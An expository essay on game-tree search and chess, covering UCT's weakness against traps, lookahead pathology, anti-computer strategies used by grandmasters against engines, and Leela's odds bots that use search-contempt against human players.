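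The researchers then let UCT search as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. The results below are for one chess position at each level, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

| Trap level | UCT's preferred move | Best move according to 7-ply minimax | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
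| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

The move into the trap should score −1 in every row. UCT rated it below the other two moves each time, so it would have avoided all four traps. But at levels 5 and 7 the margin was 0.010 or less, which is very small for the difference between a good move and a certain loss.

One possible explanation is that UCT had hardly searched the trap because the move leading to it seemed unpromising. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment by starting the search inside the trap and letting UCT examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT soon evaluated the level-3 trap as lost. For the level-5 trap, its estimate stayed above −0.15. It found the level-7 trap in some runs, after about five times minimax's effort, but failed in several others.

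UCT misjudged these traps even though they lay well within its search depth. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies deep, and in the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven plies deep.

The cause is that UCT averages results. The opponent may have only one winning move at each turn, and until UCT has identified these moves, weaker ones keep the average close to even. The average is also slow to recover from a bad start. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, give a formula for this. If a move has an average of v after n visits, raising the average to a threshold τ takes

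n · (τ − v) / (1 − τ)

further visits, even if every one of them returns a win. After 10,000 visits with an average of 0.2, reaching 0.7 takes another 16,667.

They also tested deeper refutations of tempting moves. In artificial games lasting 20 plies, one first move led to a forced win, while the other looked better on average but lost to correct play. In games where early samples made the wrong move look better and the player's own winning line was short, UCT needed 148 rounds to settle on the winning move if the opponent's refutation was also short. If the refutation was deep, it needed 3,800, about 26 times as many. This is direct evidence that delaying a consequence can make a planner's task much harder, although a planner with enough time still finds the right move.

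Most mistakes in chess do not lose by force within a few moves. The same paper defines a soft trap as a move that lets the opponent force a significant advantage. In 52% of 50 complete grandmaster games, the researchers found at least one position where a two-ply and an eight-ply search gave the best move significantly different values. They took this difference as the sign of a soft trap. UCT with GNU Chess's evaluation function and 50,000 rounds per move played only about as well as a two-ply minimax search with the same function.

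Later programs addressed this weakness by combining the two methods. One extension, MCTS-Solver, records proven wins and losses separately, so that averaging no longer hides a forced loss. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, Lanctot, Winands and colleagues (2014) had the program keep a minimax value for each position alongside its average, and choose which moves to explore by a weighted mix of the two. They tested it on Breakthrough, a game in which the first piece to reach the far side wins and traps are a known problem for sampling. With a weight of 40% on the minimax value, the program won 82.3% of its games against an otherwise identical version without the minimax value.

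Leela Chess Zero also relies on sampling, but its neural network directs the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that even without search, the network has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. A program guided by such a strong network is much less likely to overlook a forced win than one that relies on random play. The trap experiments are therefore evidence about plain UCT and don't show that modern engines have the same weakness.

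### Games with only one right move

More search can also make UCT's choices worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed this with a family of artificial games they call critical win-loss games. Every position is a win for one player or the other. If the player to move is losing, all moves lose. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate, which is the same for both players. A winning player therefore cannot make a mistake when γ = 0 and has exactly one right move when γ = 1.

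To measure how unforgiving chess is by this standard, they sampled positions from games played with random moves and from games played by a strong engine. They then used Stockfish 13, searching about 20 plies deep, to estimate each position's critical rate, the share of alternatives to the best move that change which side is ahead. The rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions. By the 36th ply, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9, so chess appears to alternate between forgiving and very unforgiving phases. But this method ignores draws and treats a slip from slightly better to slightly worse as a lost game, so it probably exaggerates how unforgiving chess is.

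The researchers ran UCT on 500 artificial games for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 rounds. They drew its evaluations from the scores Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. At γ = 1, more search made UCT choose worse moves at every branching factor and exploration constant they tested. At γ = 0.9, the effect was clearest when the branching factor and exploration constant were both high, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared.

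A small example with two moves per position and γ = 1 shows why. A player in a won position has one winning move and one losing move. After the winning move, both of the opponent's replies leave the player winning. After the losing move, one of the two replies is a mistake that makes the position won for the player again. So the player is winning in three of the four positions two plies later, a share of 0.75. From a lost position, both moves leave the opponent winning, but one of the two replies to each is a mistake, so the share is 0.50.

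More generally, let b be the number of moves per position. The expected share of moves that keep a win is

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

and the share of won positions 2d plies later, with the same player to move, is

- k^(2d) + (1 − k^(2d)) / (1 + k) below a won position
- (1 − k^(2d)) / (1 + k) below a lost position

The difference between them is k^(2d). In the example k is 1/2, so the difference shrinks by three quarters with every two plies.

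| Plies ahead | Below a won position | Below a lost position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.625 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.672 | 0.656 | 0.016 |

A program choosing between a right and a wrong move has to distinguish the position that is lost for the opponent from the one that is won. If it samples positions two plies further on, about 28 samples from each make the difference between them twice its standard error. At six plies, it needs about 7,300 from each. The deeper positions carry less information about the choice, but UCT includes them in its averages, and they soon outnumber the shallow ones.

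A lower critical rate preserves more of the difference. With two moves and γ = 0.5, the difference is still 0.178 after six plies, while with 35 moves and γ = 1, it falls below 0.001 after two plies.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT with a budget of N positions is pathological at γ = 1 whenever

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

This holds even if UCT is given the true value of every position it evaluates. The proof uses an exploration constant, c, so large that UCT spreads its search evenly over the tree instead of concentrating on the better move. For 10,000 positions, c would have to be about 233,000, whereas Ramanujan and his earlier co-authors used 0.4 in chess. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about normally tuned programs. The experiments are stronger evidence because they showed the pathology at much lower values of c.

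It is still unclear whether this happens in real games. In the artificial games, the evaluation error at each position is independent of the errors at neighbouring positions, but a real evaluation function that misjudges one position will often misjudge the next in the same way. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave the question to future work.

### Each method has its own weaknesses

Minimax was also pathological in the critical win-loss games, especially when γ was 0.7 or higher. In other games, the two methods differed sharply.

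| Game | Minimax | UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Chess positions with level-5 and level-7 traps | Finds the trap with a search of six or eight plies | Rates the trap almost as highly as the best move |
| Chess without any chess knowledge | Scores 26% against UCT with two plies, 6% with four and 4% with six | Scores 74%, 94% and 96% |
| Pearl's game | Chooses worse as it searches deeper | Shows little or no pathology |

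Ramanujan and colleagues ran the chess match without chess knowledge. They gave both programs similar numbers of positions to search, and minimax judged each position at the edge of its search by a single random play-out. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran UCT on Pearl's game, though only on versions small enough to fit in a computer's memory. With more search, UCT's choices stayed about as good or improved, whereas Nau had seen minimax's choices in the same kind of game decline until they were no better than chance.

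Whether a position is complex therefore depends on the planner. A chess position full of short forced wins is difficult for plain UCT but easy for minimax, while Pearl's game causes more trouble for minimax. A player who complicates the game without knowing how the opponent searches may choose positions that the opponent handles best. Search-contempt, a chess method that seeks out difficult positions in odds games, also depends on who finds them difficult.

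Even the right kind of position may not help the weaker side. In a critical win-loss game with γ = 1, both players have to find the only winning move whenever they are ahead. If the stronger planner starts to err on half its turns, the weaker one gains only if it still finds the right move more than half the time. Nau's one-ply search did this in Pearl's game, choosing correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the stronger planner.

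## Match records: chess masters against engines

In the 1990s and early 2000s, chess programs beat almost everyone but still lost games to leading grandmasters. Players who faced them developed anti-computer play, a style that targets the programs' known weaknesses. The players searched far fewer positions than the programs did, so they needed positions that were harder for the program than for themselves.

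### What anti-computer play consisted of

The usual advice for playing against programs was to close the position and follow a slow plan. In a closed position, the two sides' pawns block each other in the centre and keep the pieces apart. This leaves few captures and checks to calculate, which takes away the programs' greatest strength. Short traps were pointless because the search would find them. A slow plan, such as preparing a pawn that will become unstoppable many moves later, exploits the horizon effect because its result lies beyond the program's search depth. The human player can see the plan without searching that far, because few of the opponent's replies interfere with it.

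This style makes the game more complex only by delaying the consequences of moves. It leaves fewer options worth considering, and masters know such positions well, so the game becomes simpler for the human player. In *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, Larry Kaufman (2008), who worked on the engine Rybka, praised the grandmaster Vadim Milov for avoiding complicated tactics, "which is of course the proper strategy against a computer".

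A second recommendation was to avoid exchanging pieces, because fewer pieces mean fewer moves, which lets the program search deeper. But the gain is modest, since even halving the options adds only a few plies. Keeping the pieces on the board also leaves more material for the tactics that the human player wants to avoid. The two recommendations are compatible only when locked pawns keep the remaining pieces from reaching each other.

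Some players also opened with unusual or slightly inferior moves to take the program out of its opening book, a store of prepared moves. But the resulting position can be unfamiliar to the human player too.

David Levy, an international master, specialised in giving programs quiet positions with little to calculate. In 1978 he beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of that year, by 3½–1½. This slow style still worked for a player of his level in 1984, when he beat Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, by 4–0, but in 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

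### Kasparov's openings in 1997

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and played an updated version in May 1997. The machine examined about 200 million positions per second. In the third game of the second match, Kasparov began by moving his queen's pawn one square instead of the usual two. This took Deep Blue out of its book of stored opening moves, and he expected it to play the opening poorly without them. The game ended in a draw. He tried similar openings in other games and lost the match 2½–3½, with one win, two losses and three draws.

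The unusual openings also kept Kasparov from using some of his own knowledge. He was famous for sharp, deeply prepared openings, and he later wrote that "while I was playing anti-computer chess I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess". He also had a poor model of his opponent because IBM did not give him Deep Blue's recent games, while its team could study hundreds of his. The rules let the team change the program between games, so a weakness he found in one game might be gone by the next.

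In the last game, Kasparov returned to a standard defence but made an early mistake, and Deep Blue gave up a knight for a decisive attack. Programs of the time seldom gave up material without a quick return, but this sacrifice was in the opening book.

Kasparov's openings did not give him the advantage he had hoped for, but six games are too few to show that they cost him the match. He won the first game with a quiet set-up and lost the second with the Ruy López, one of the best-known openings. He blamed the final loss mainly on tiredness and on his unhappiness with the IBM team's conduct.

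### Kramnik's slow games and his attacks

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match against Deep Fritz 4–4 in Bahrain in October 2002. He lost a second match to the program 4–2 in Bonn in 2006. Kramnik changed his style within each match, which allows a rough comparison between styles.

| Match | Games | Kramnik's approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2 and 3 | Slow, aiming for a long-term advantage | Two wins |
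| 2002 | 6 | Sacrificed a piece for an attack | Loss |
| 2006 | 1 to 5 | Slow, positional play | Four draws and a loss |
| 2006 | 6 | Sharp opening, needing a win to level the match | Loss |

Kramnik won the second game in Bahrain after an early queen exchange, which contradicts the advice to keep pieces on the board. Exchanging queens leaves fewer possible moves and so lets a program search deeper, but the advantage Kramnik was slowly building was still too far ahead for Deep Fritz to find.

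In the sixth game, Kramnik already had the better position when he gave up a piece to attack. The attack made the position far more complicated, but Deep Fritz found a defence that stopped it. Kramnik then resigned, although later analysis found that the program probably could not have forced a win. He misjudged his attacking chances and then his defensive ones, while the program handled the complications well.

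If style made no difference and each of these three games from 2002 were a coin toss, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of Kramnik winning the slow games and losing the attacking one, so the comparison is only suggestive. Preparation may also explain part of the result. The organisers froze the program before the match and gave Kramnik a copy to practise against for several months. He could also stop any game that went past 56 moves and analyse it overnight with the program's help. Kasparov had none of these advantages in his 1997 match.

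By 2006 the slow style no longer won games, but it still usually drew them. Kramnik's only loss in the first five games came when he overlooked a checkmate in one move in an even position. A draw in the sixth game would have lost him the match, so his sharp opening there may have been a gamble and does not imply that he expected the program to handle a sharp position badly.

### Locked positions and fortresses

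Hikaru Nakamura's 2008 win over Rybka, then the top engine, is the most extreme example of closing the position. Each player had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura drew Rybka's pawns forward until they were completely blocked. He then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka's evaluation now put it well ahead, but it could not break through.

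Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka avoided the draw by advancing a pawn, a serious error that opened the position. It was also very short of time by then, and Nakamura broke through and checkmated it on move 271. Three minutes for 271 moves averages about two thirds of a second per move. The long wait exploited Rybka's false evaluation and used up the time it needed to search.

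Nakamura had found the method by practice. Copeland remembers him and other masters barely managing draws against engines in locked positions and refining their approach by trial and error, since a program that doesn't learn repeats its mistakes. This is a good way to build an opponent model, but nobody has reported how many attempts failed, so we can infer little about the method's success rate from the famous win.

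In *More on computers and humans* (2008), the chess writer Dana Mackenzie describes reaching a blocked position by accident in a 2004 game against Fritz 7, which was set to a reduced strength. He had blundered away a lot of material. A human opponent would have advanced pawns to open lines for the rooks, but Fritz delayed those advances and exchanged a bishop that could have helped it break through. Mackenzie then blocked the position, and the game was drawn on move 192. After fifteen minutes of analysis, the later Fritz 9 still rated one of the blocked positions as 2.6 pawns better for White. Mackenzie thought White could not make progress, though he checked possible attempts in a long postscript.

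Both games involve a fortress. A wrong evaluation of a fortress matters only if it changes which move the program ranks first. In 2017, the physicist Roger Penrose's institute published a position that shows this. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. Engines gave Black an overwhelming advantage, but Black's queen and rooks cannot move and all three bishops are confined to the dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king around on the light squares.

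White can lose the draw by capturing a rook with a pawn, which lets Black's other pieces out. A program playing White may score every move as hopeless and still draw, as long as it rates a safe king move above those captures. The position is therefore good evidence of a blind spot in evaluation but weak evidence that a person could exploit it. Rybka's evaluation error against Nakamura did affect its play, because a program that scores its position as winning will take risks to avoid a draw.

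Kaufman saw a similar problem in a 2008 match in which Rybka started most games with less material than its opponent, Milov. In one game that Rybka lost, the position closed early, and Milov calmly built up an attack on the king while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay. When behind in material, Rybka had often closed the position itself because this made a draw more likely, which led it into the positions it played worst. Kaufman planned to discourage this, partly by raising the engine's contempt setting, which makes it rate draws lower. Milov thought he could compete without extra material if he had a copy of the program and about a month to prepare. Kaufman doubted that any human could score more than about 30%, even with White in every game.

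### Arimaa: complexity in the rules

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa to be difficult for computers and published its rules in 2002. People can play it with an ordinary chess set. Before the game, each player arranges their pieces in one of 64,864,800 ways, so programs can't rely on an opening book. Each turn has up to four steps, which gives about 17,000 options, compared with about 35 in chess. A program that examines a billion positions can look 2.1 turns ahead with a full search and 4.3 with ideal alpha-beta search, little more than a third as far as in chess.

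Captures also come later and less often in Arimaa than in chess. The first typically comes on turn 12 rather than turn 6, and an average game has eight rather than seventeen. A program therefore has to judge positions in which neither side is ahead in material, which early programs did badly. The same rules hinder people much less, because they do not list 17,000 options before choosing a move.

Syed offered $10,000 to the first program that could beat each of three leading human players in a three-game series, using an ordinary home computer. The offer was due to expire in 2020. David Wu's program Sharp won the prize in 2015, thirteen years after the rules were published, with an overall score of 7–2. Wu had used games by strong players to train the program to rank moves, so it could examine the promising ones first and spend little time on the rest. The large number of possible moves therefore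 protected human players much less than before.

Arimaa's designer added complexity that hurt programs more than people, but even in this game the best human players did not seek the most complicated positions. Programs were stronger once captures had opened up the board, because they found tactics that people overlooked. People therefore played conservatively, accumulated small advantages, and sometimes beat leading programs without losing a piece.

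### How programs closed the gaps

Selective search made it harder to hide a slow plan from programs, because they could follow promising lines past their old search horizon. Better software mattered at least as much as faster hardware. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, scored nine wins and a draw in a tournament in Buenos Aires, with a performance rating of 2898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. With ideal alpha-beta search and 35 options per turn, that difference alone would reduce search depth by about five plies. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, but its performance was still well above ordinary grandmaster level.

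Learned evaluation gave engines another way to counter slow plans. Early evaluation functions used rules written by programmers and gave great weight to material. In 2020, Stockfish added a neural network trained on the scores of a very large number of positions. If cramped pieces or a gradual build-up near the king usually lead to trouble, such a network can learn to score them as bad long before the search reaches any loss of material. The program can then avoid the slow plan without searching to the end of it.

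In two team events in Bilbao in 2004 and 2005, grandmasters played 24 games against leading programs, winning two, drawing eleven and losing eleven. One of those wins, by Ruslan Ponomariov against Fritz on 21 November 2005, remains the last known human victory over a top program under normal tournament conditions. In 2025 and 2026, anti-computer play no longer offered a realistic way to beat a full-strength engine from the normal starting position. Fortresses remained a partial exception, though Stockfish 18 had narrowed it. People can still beat engines in odds games, where they start with extra material.

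Longer records show the same decline. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague matched equal numbers of people and programs every year from 1986 to 1997. The human side took 62% of the points in 1991, 50% in 1994, 46% in 1996 and 49.5% in 1997. The early events featured local players and anti-computer specialists, and the later ones included more masters and grandmasters, so the programs improved more than these figures suggest. The totals combine every style of play, and the hardware, software and opponents changed from year to year, so the results cannot show how much a different approach would have changed the same person's score against the same program.

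### Surprising a human opponent

Grandmasters now use engines to prepare a related tactic against each other. Top players all prepare with similar programs, so an opponent has probably studied the engine's first choice. In *The search for less than perfection (or when -0.07 > 0.11)* (2024), the English grandmaster Jon Speelman says he normally has an engine display three lines. If several moves are about equally good, he suggests concentrating on the lower-ranked ones, which a hurried opponent may have overlooked.

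Speelman's main example is a game between Praggnanandhaa and Ian Nepomniachtchi at the 2024 Candidates, the tournament that decides who challenges the world champion. On move 18, Praggnanandhaa made a rook move that looked natural to a person. When Speelman ran Stockfish for a minute, it ranked this move sixth, at −0.07, and scored its first choice at 0.11, so the surprise was less than a fifth of a pawn worse by the engine's measure. After Praggnanandhaa's next move, Nepomniachtchi thought for 40 minutes. He defended well at first but later made a mistake. By then Praggnanandhaa had reached the end of his preparation, or could not remember it, and he missed a very difficult winning line.

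In this tactic, neither player can search much further than the other during the game, but one sees further ahead because they have already analysed the position at home with an engine. Orton modelled this advantage as precomputation. It lasts only as long as the opponent follows the prepared lines and the player remembers them.

An engine may easily evaluate such a position. In 2015 Nakamura prepared a new pawn move against Sergey Karjakin that engines scored at 0.00, because the main lines ended in a draw by repeated checks. Karjakin faced many complicated variations and immediately made a decisive error. *Beware the Centaur's Hooves* (Speelman, 2026) includes an example from before computers, the gambit that Frank Marshall introduced against José Raúl Capablanca in New York in 1918. Capablanca worked out a defence at the board and won.

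Several surprises at the 2026 Candidates affected players' clocks before their positions. *Chess 2026 Candidates First Half Recap* (columbiachessclub, 2026) reviews the decisive games of the first half and records how long players thought.

| Game | Surprise | Effect on the clock | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praggnanandhaa–Giri | Praggnanandhaa chose an opening that few grandmasters study | After move 17, Giri had under an hour left and Praggnanandhaa 1 hour 48 minutes | Praggnanandhaa |
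| Sindarov–Caruana | Javokhir Sindarov made a rare bishop move | By move 16, Caruana had under an hour left and Sindarov almost all his time | Sindarov |
| Caruana–Wei Yi | Wei Yi chose a surprise line but was soon out of his own preparation | Wei Yi spent 27 and 21 minutes on two consecutive moves | Caruana, in 19 moves |

Giri and Caruana both came through the opening reasonably well, but then had less time for the rest of the game. ChessBase (2026) reports that Sindarov had checked his line specifically for this opponent. *Sindarov Takes Down Caruana To Grab Sole Lead; Giri Beats Esipenko* (2026) reports that he agreed afterwards that preparation accounted for a large part of the win. Wei Yi's loss to Caruana shows the risk. Wei Yi chose a difficult position and then didn't know what to do in it when Caruana replied with natural moves. The recap covers only decisive games, so it can't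 show how often a surprise led to a draw.

Nakamura chose the complications in his fifth-round loss to Sindarov, which makes the game a less straightforward example of the strategy. He had said that the game was his last chance to fight for first place, and he gave up two pawns in what The Week in Chess' *FIDE Candidates Tournament 2026 (5)* (2026) calls a "razor sharp variation". His preparation did not cover Sindarov's castling on move 12. He thought for 67 minutes, then advanced a pawn on the edge of the board, when a knight move would have kept the game complicated but equal.

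The Spectator's *Candidates Tournament* (2026) notes that the knight move was extremely hard to judge without a computer, since it left White three pawns down. Nakamura, who had made the game harder for both players and was the first to go wrong, blamed his analysts. "I had a file and it didn't have the move castles," he said (Firstpost, 2026). Castling was rare in this position, but the engine recommended it, according to columbiachessclub, so Sindarov could surprise his opponent without playing a worse move.

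Sindarov then played Gukesh Dommaraju for the world title in Geneva. Gukesh was two points behind by the ninth game, in December 2026, and chose the Modern Defence to create winning chances with Black. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) describes the game as the most error-ridden of the match. Sindarov missed several opportunities to win, and they drew after 41 moves. Gukesh had induced mistakes, but he had come closer to losing than to winning and was still two points behind with five games left.

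## Handicapped engines against people: programs that seek difficult positions

The developers of Leela Chess Zero have built programs for odds games that seek complications as Gukesh did, but from the first move of every game. In 2025, one beat leading grandmasters at blitz after starting without a rook. The programs choose moves that a perfect opponent would punish, because people often fail to. This is complexity inflation, and it works, but the better planner is using it, as in Rampal's game with the box of items.

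### When a worse move is worth playing

A minimax program assumes its opponent will make the best replies, so it plays the same way against a novice as against an expert, as Carmel and Markovitch (1994) noted in *The M\* Algorithm*. This matters most in a lost position, where every move loses against perfect replies but some moves are much harder to answer than others.

Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, asked when a program should choose an objectively worse move because the opponent is likely to answer it badly. In his simplified model, the program knows the true value of every position and has two moves. The opponent has one right and one wrong reply to each. Suppose the worse move costs the program c if the opponent replies correctly, and a wrong reply to either move gains it g. The worse move is the better choice if

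(q_w − q_b) · g > c

where q_w and q_b are the chances of a wrong reply after the worse move and after the best move.

The possible gain therefore has to be larger than the loss from playing the worse move, which is Jansen's first rule. The worse move also has to make the opponent more likely to err, because a trap gains nothing against an opponent who would have erred anyway.

How much a program can give up without losing more than it gains depends on how well it predicts its opponent's mistakes. Suppose it plays the worse move only when it predicts that the opponent would answer that move wrongly and the best move correctly. Jansen's model then gives these limits on the loss, as a share of the possible gain.

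| How often the opponent errs | Program mispredicts 20% of replies | Program mispredicts 5% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of positions | 60% | 90% |
| 10% of positions | 28% | 67% |
| 1% of positions | 4% | 16% |

If an opponent errs in only one position in a hundred, most of the mistakes the program predicts will be false alarms, even if its predictions are right 95% of the time. The program should therefore give up very little to reach a position where it predicts a mistake.

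Jansen tested the idea on people in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The queen's side wins with perfect play, but the win is difficult and the fifty-move rule limits how long it can take. The program played the rook's side with a database of perfect play for every position. One version always chose the best defence. Another used common human rules of thumb to estimate which positions people would find difficult, and could choose a slightly worse defence to reach them. People made larger errors on average against the second version. The database removed one of the usual risks of setting traps, because the program could look up exactly how much a trap would weaken its defence.

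### Early programs with opponent models

In 1993, research groups in Haifa and Maastricht independently found a way to include the opponent's judgement in the search. *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search* (Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues, 1993) describes the Maastricht version, in which the program has two evaluation functions, its own and one it attributes to the opponent. It uses the opponent's function to predict each reply and its own to evaluate the resulting position. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) also gives the modelled opponent a model of the program, which can contain a further model of the opponent, and so on.

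*Nosce Hostem* (Donkers, 2003) gives a small example. A safe move is worth 7 to the program, and a riskier move allows two replies, worth 6 and 8 to the program. Minimax values the riskier move at 6, because it assumes the opponent's best reply, so the program plays the safe move. But if the program predicts that the opponent's evaluation function will wrongly prefer the other reply, it can play the riskier move. It gains one point over the safe move if the prediction is right and loses one if it is wrong, so the riskier move is better on average only if the prediction is right more than half the time.

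The practical gains were small. *Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search* (2001) tested an Othello program against opponents that searched less deeply. According to Donkers, the advantage over ordinary minimax was at most 4%, even though the program knew the opponent's evaluation function exactly. He also describes an early experiment in kalah, in which a method that allowed for mistakes gained 0.21 stones per game over minimax, while one extra ply of search gained 1.61. Opponent models can also reduce search depth, because they allow less pruning.

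Donkers concluded that opponent-model search was clearly less useful than researchers had expected. A program can mispredict the opponent's reply or misjudge the position that follows. In *Opponent-Model Search in Bao*, Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk therefore require both good predictions and good evaluations. Good evaluations will be particularly hard for a weak planner to produce.

Gordon and Reda (2006), in *Trappy Minimax*, set traps without modelling a particular opponent. Many programs search one ply ahead, then two, and so on, and therefore already have a series of evaluations for each move. Their program looked for replies that seemed good for the opponent in the shallower searches but turned out badly in the deepest one. It measured this contrast on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied it by the extra gain if the opponent fell for the trap.

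In one worked example, a move guarantees the program 6 points. One reply looks good for the opponent at depths 3 to 9, but at depth 10 it gives the program 12 points. The trap's value is the contrast between these evaluations, 0.792, multiplied by the extra gain of 6 points, or about 4.75. The program scales this value down and adds it to the move's score. The addition is at most a quarter of the guaranteed score, so the program never sacrifices much for a trap.

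Gordon and Reda's Othello program won two games and lost four against ordinary minimax searching to the same depth. Against opponents that searched less deeply, it had a better final score than ordinary minimax in four of six comparisons. It then won 40 of 50 games against people on Yahoo! Games, but the version without traps won 39 of 50, and a difference of one win is no evidence of an advantage. People fell for 61 of the program's 198 traps, but Gordon and Reda did not measure how often people made similar mistakes when there was no trap.

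### How Leela's odds bots work

Larry Kaufman, who prepared Rybka for its 2008 handicap match, helps run Leela's odds bots, which play handicap games on Lichess. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he describes three main improvements.

The first technique was contempt, which in Rybka meant rating draws lower. Leela's version rescales the network's estimated chances of a win, draw and loss to account for the difference in strength between the players. For about a year, this was the bots' only special feature.

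The second was training. The developers trained strong existing networks further on odds games against other networks that imitate human play, including Maia, which was trained on games between people. The handicapped side always had the same colour in these games, so the network learned strong odds play for one colour and human play for the other. Each new network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, whereas training one from scratch would have taken millions.

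Networks trained this way were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which one of these networks played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and the network won fourteen games, drew two and lost two. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in its three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

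The third improvement, added in February 2025, was search-contempt.

### Freezing the opponent's choices

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed how Leela's tree search treats the opponent. The ordinary search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n_a)

Q, c and n_a mean the same as in the UCT formula, and N is the number of visits to the position. The new term is P, the probability the network gave the move before the search. Joshi's version adds one number, the search-contempt limit, and works as follows:

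1. In positions where Leela is to move, the search always uses the formula.
2. In positions where the opponent is to move, it uses the formula until the number of visits reaches the limit.
3. It then records how it has divided those visits among the opponent's replies.
4. On every later visit, it picks a reply at random in the recorded proportions, even if it has since found that some replies are much better than others.
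5. When the search ends, Leela plays the move that it has visited most.

Suppose Leela is a queen down and the limit is ten visits. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, a quiet move is worth −0.8. A tricky move has a natural-looking reply that leaves Leela at +0.2 and a hidden refutation that leaves it at −0.95. In the first ten visits, the search chooses the natural reply eight times and the refutation twice. If it freezes these proportions, the tricky move averages −0.03, so Leela plays it.

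An ordinary search eventually finds how strong the refutation is and visits it more and more often. Once 98% of the visits go to the refutation, the tricky move averages −0.93, and Leela chooses the quiet move. That choice is correct against a perfect opponent but unhelpful against a person who would probably have missed the refutation.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against the same opponent:

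| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search wins | Search-contempt wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, more computation finds better continuations for Leela but also better replies for its opponent. The first effect is larger up to about 800 positions. Beyond that, the search increasingly rejects the moves that give Leela practical chances. This differs from the lookahead pathology in Nau's experiments because the deeper search may evaluate the position more accurately, but for a much stronger opponent than the real one.

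Search-contempt keeps the imagined opponent weak while Leela continues to improve its own play, so the extra computation helps Leela find ways to exploit a likely mistake. Joshi does not identify the opponent or report how many games the percentages are based on, so the results may not apply to every player. He reports that the method gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online. A 150-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 70%.

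The best search budget for the older method varied with the handicap. The developers used about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. A plausible reason is that Leela needs fewer mistakes from its opponent when it is missing only a knight, so accurate play against good replies matters more.

The frozen proportions come from Leela's own early search, so they only roughly predict what a particular person will do. They can also lead Leela into bad positions. In Joshi's example from normal chess, Leela played itself with a limit of five visits. The ordinary search chose a rook move that kept the game level. Search-contempt chose a pawn advance that the network initially rated as equal but that was objectively worth −0.82.

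To prevent such blunders, the developers later split the search budget between an ordinary search and one that still uses the frozen replies. Kolby McGowan, who generates training games for the project, wrote in Kaufman's forum thread that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. Search-contempt has therefore reduced the problem but not removed it.

### What the bots do to a position

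The bots' clearest habit is avoiding exchanges. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess article, shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this made its position objectively worse. The bots also choose pawn structures that people rarely encounter. The article points out that a stronger opponent could punish these moves, which makes Leela itself exploitable, like Kroer and Sandholm's exploiter.

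Avoiding exchanges when behind in material is sensible even against an opponent with no particular weakness. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Even exchanges leave the difference in material unchanged but increase it as a share of what remains. The bots' success therefore can't all be due to positions that are especially difficult for people.

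### Results against people

Leela's odds bots had played over a million games on Lichess by December 2025. The figures below come from more specific records, where we know more about the opponents and playing conditions.

| Opponents | Leela without | Time per player | Leela's result | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | A knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 83% |
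| Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | 14–2 | 88% |
| Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses | 68% |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | A rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% |
| Players in Jerusalem | A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |

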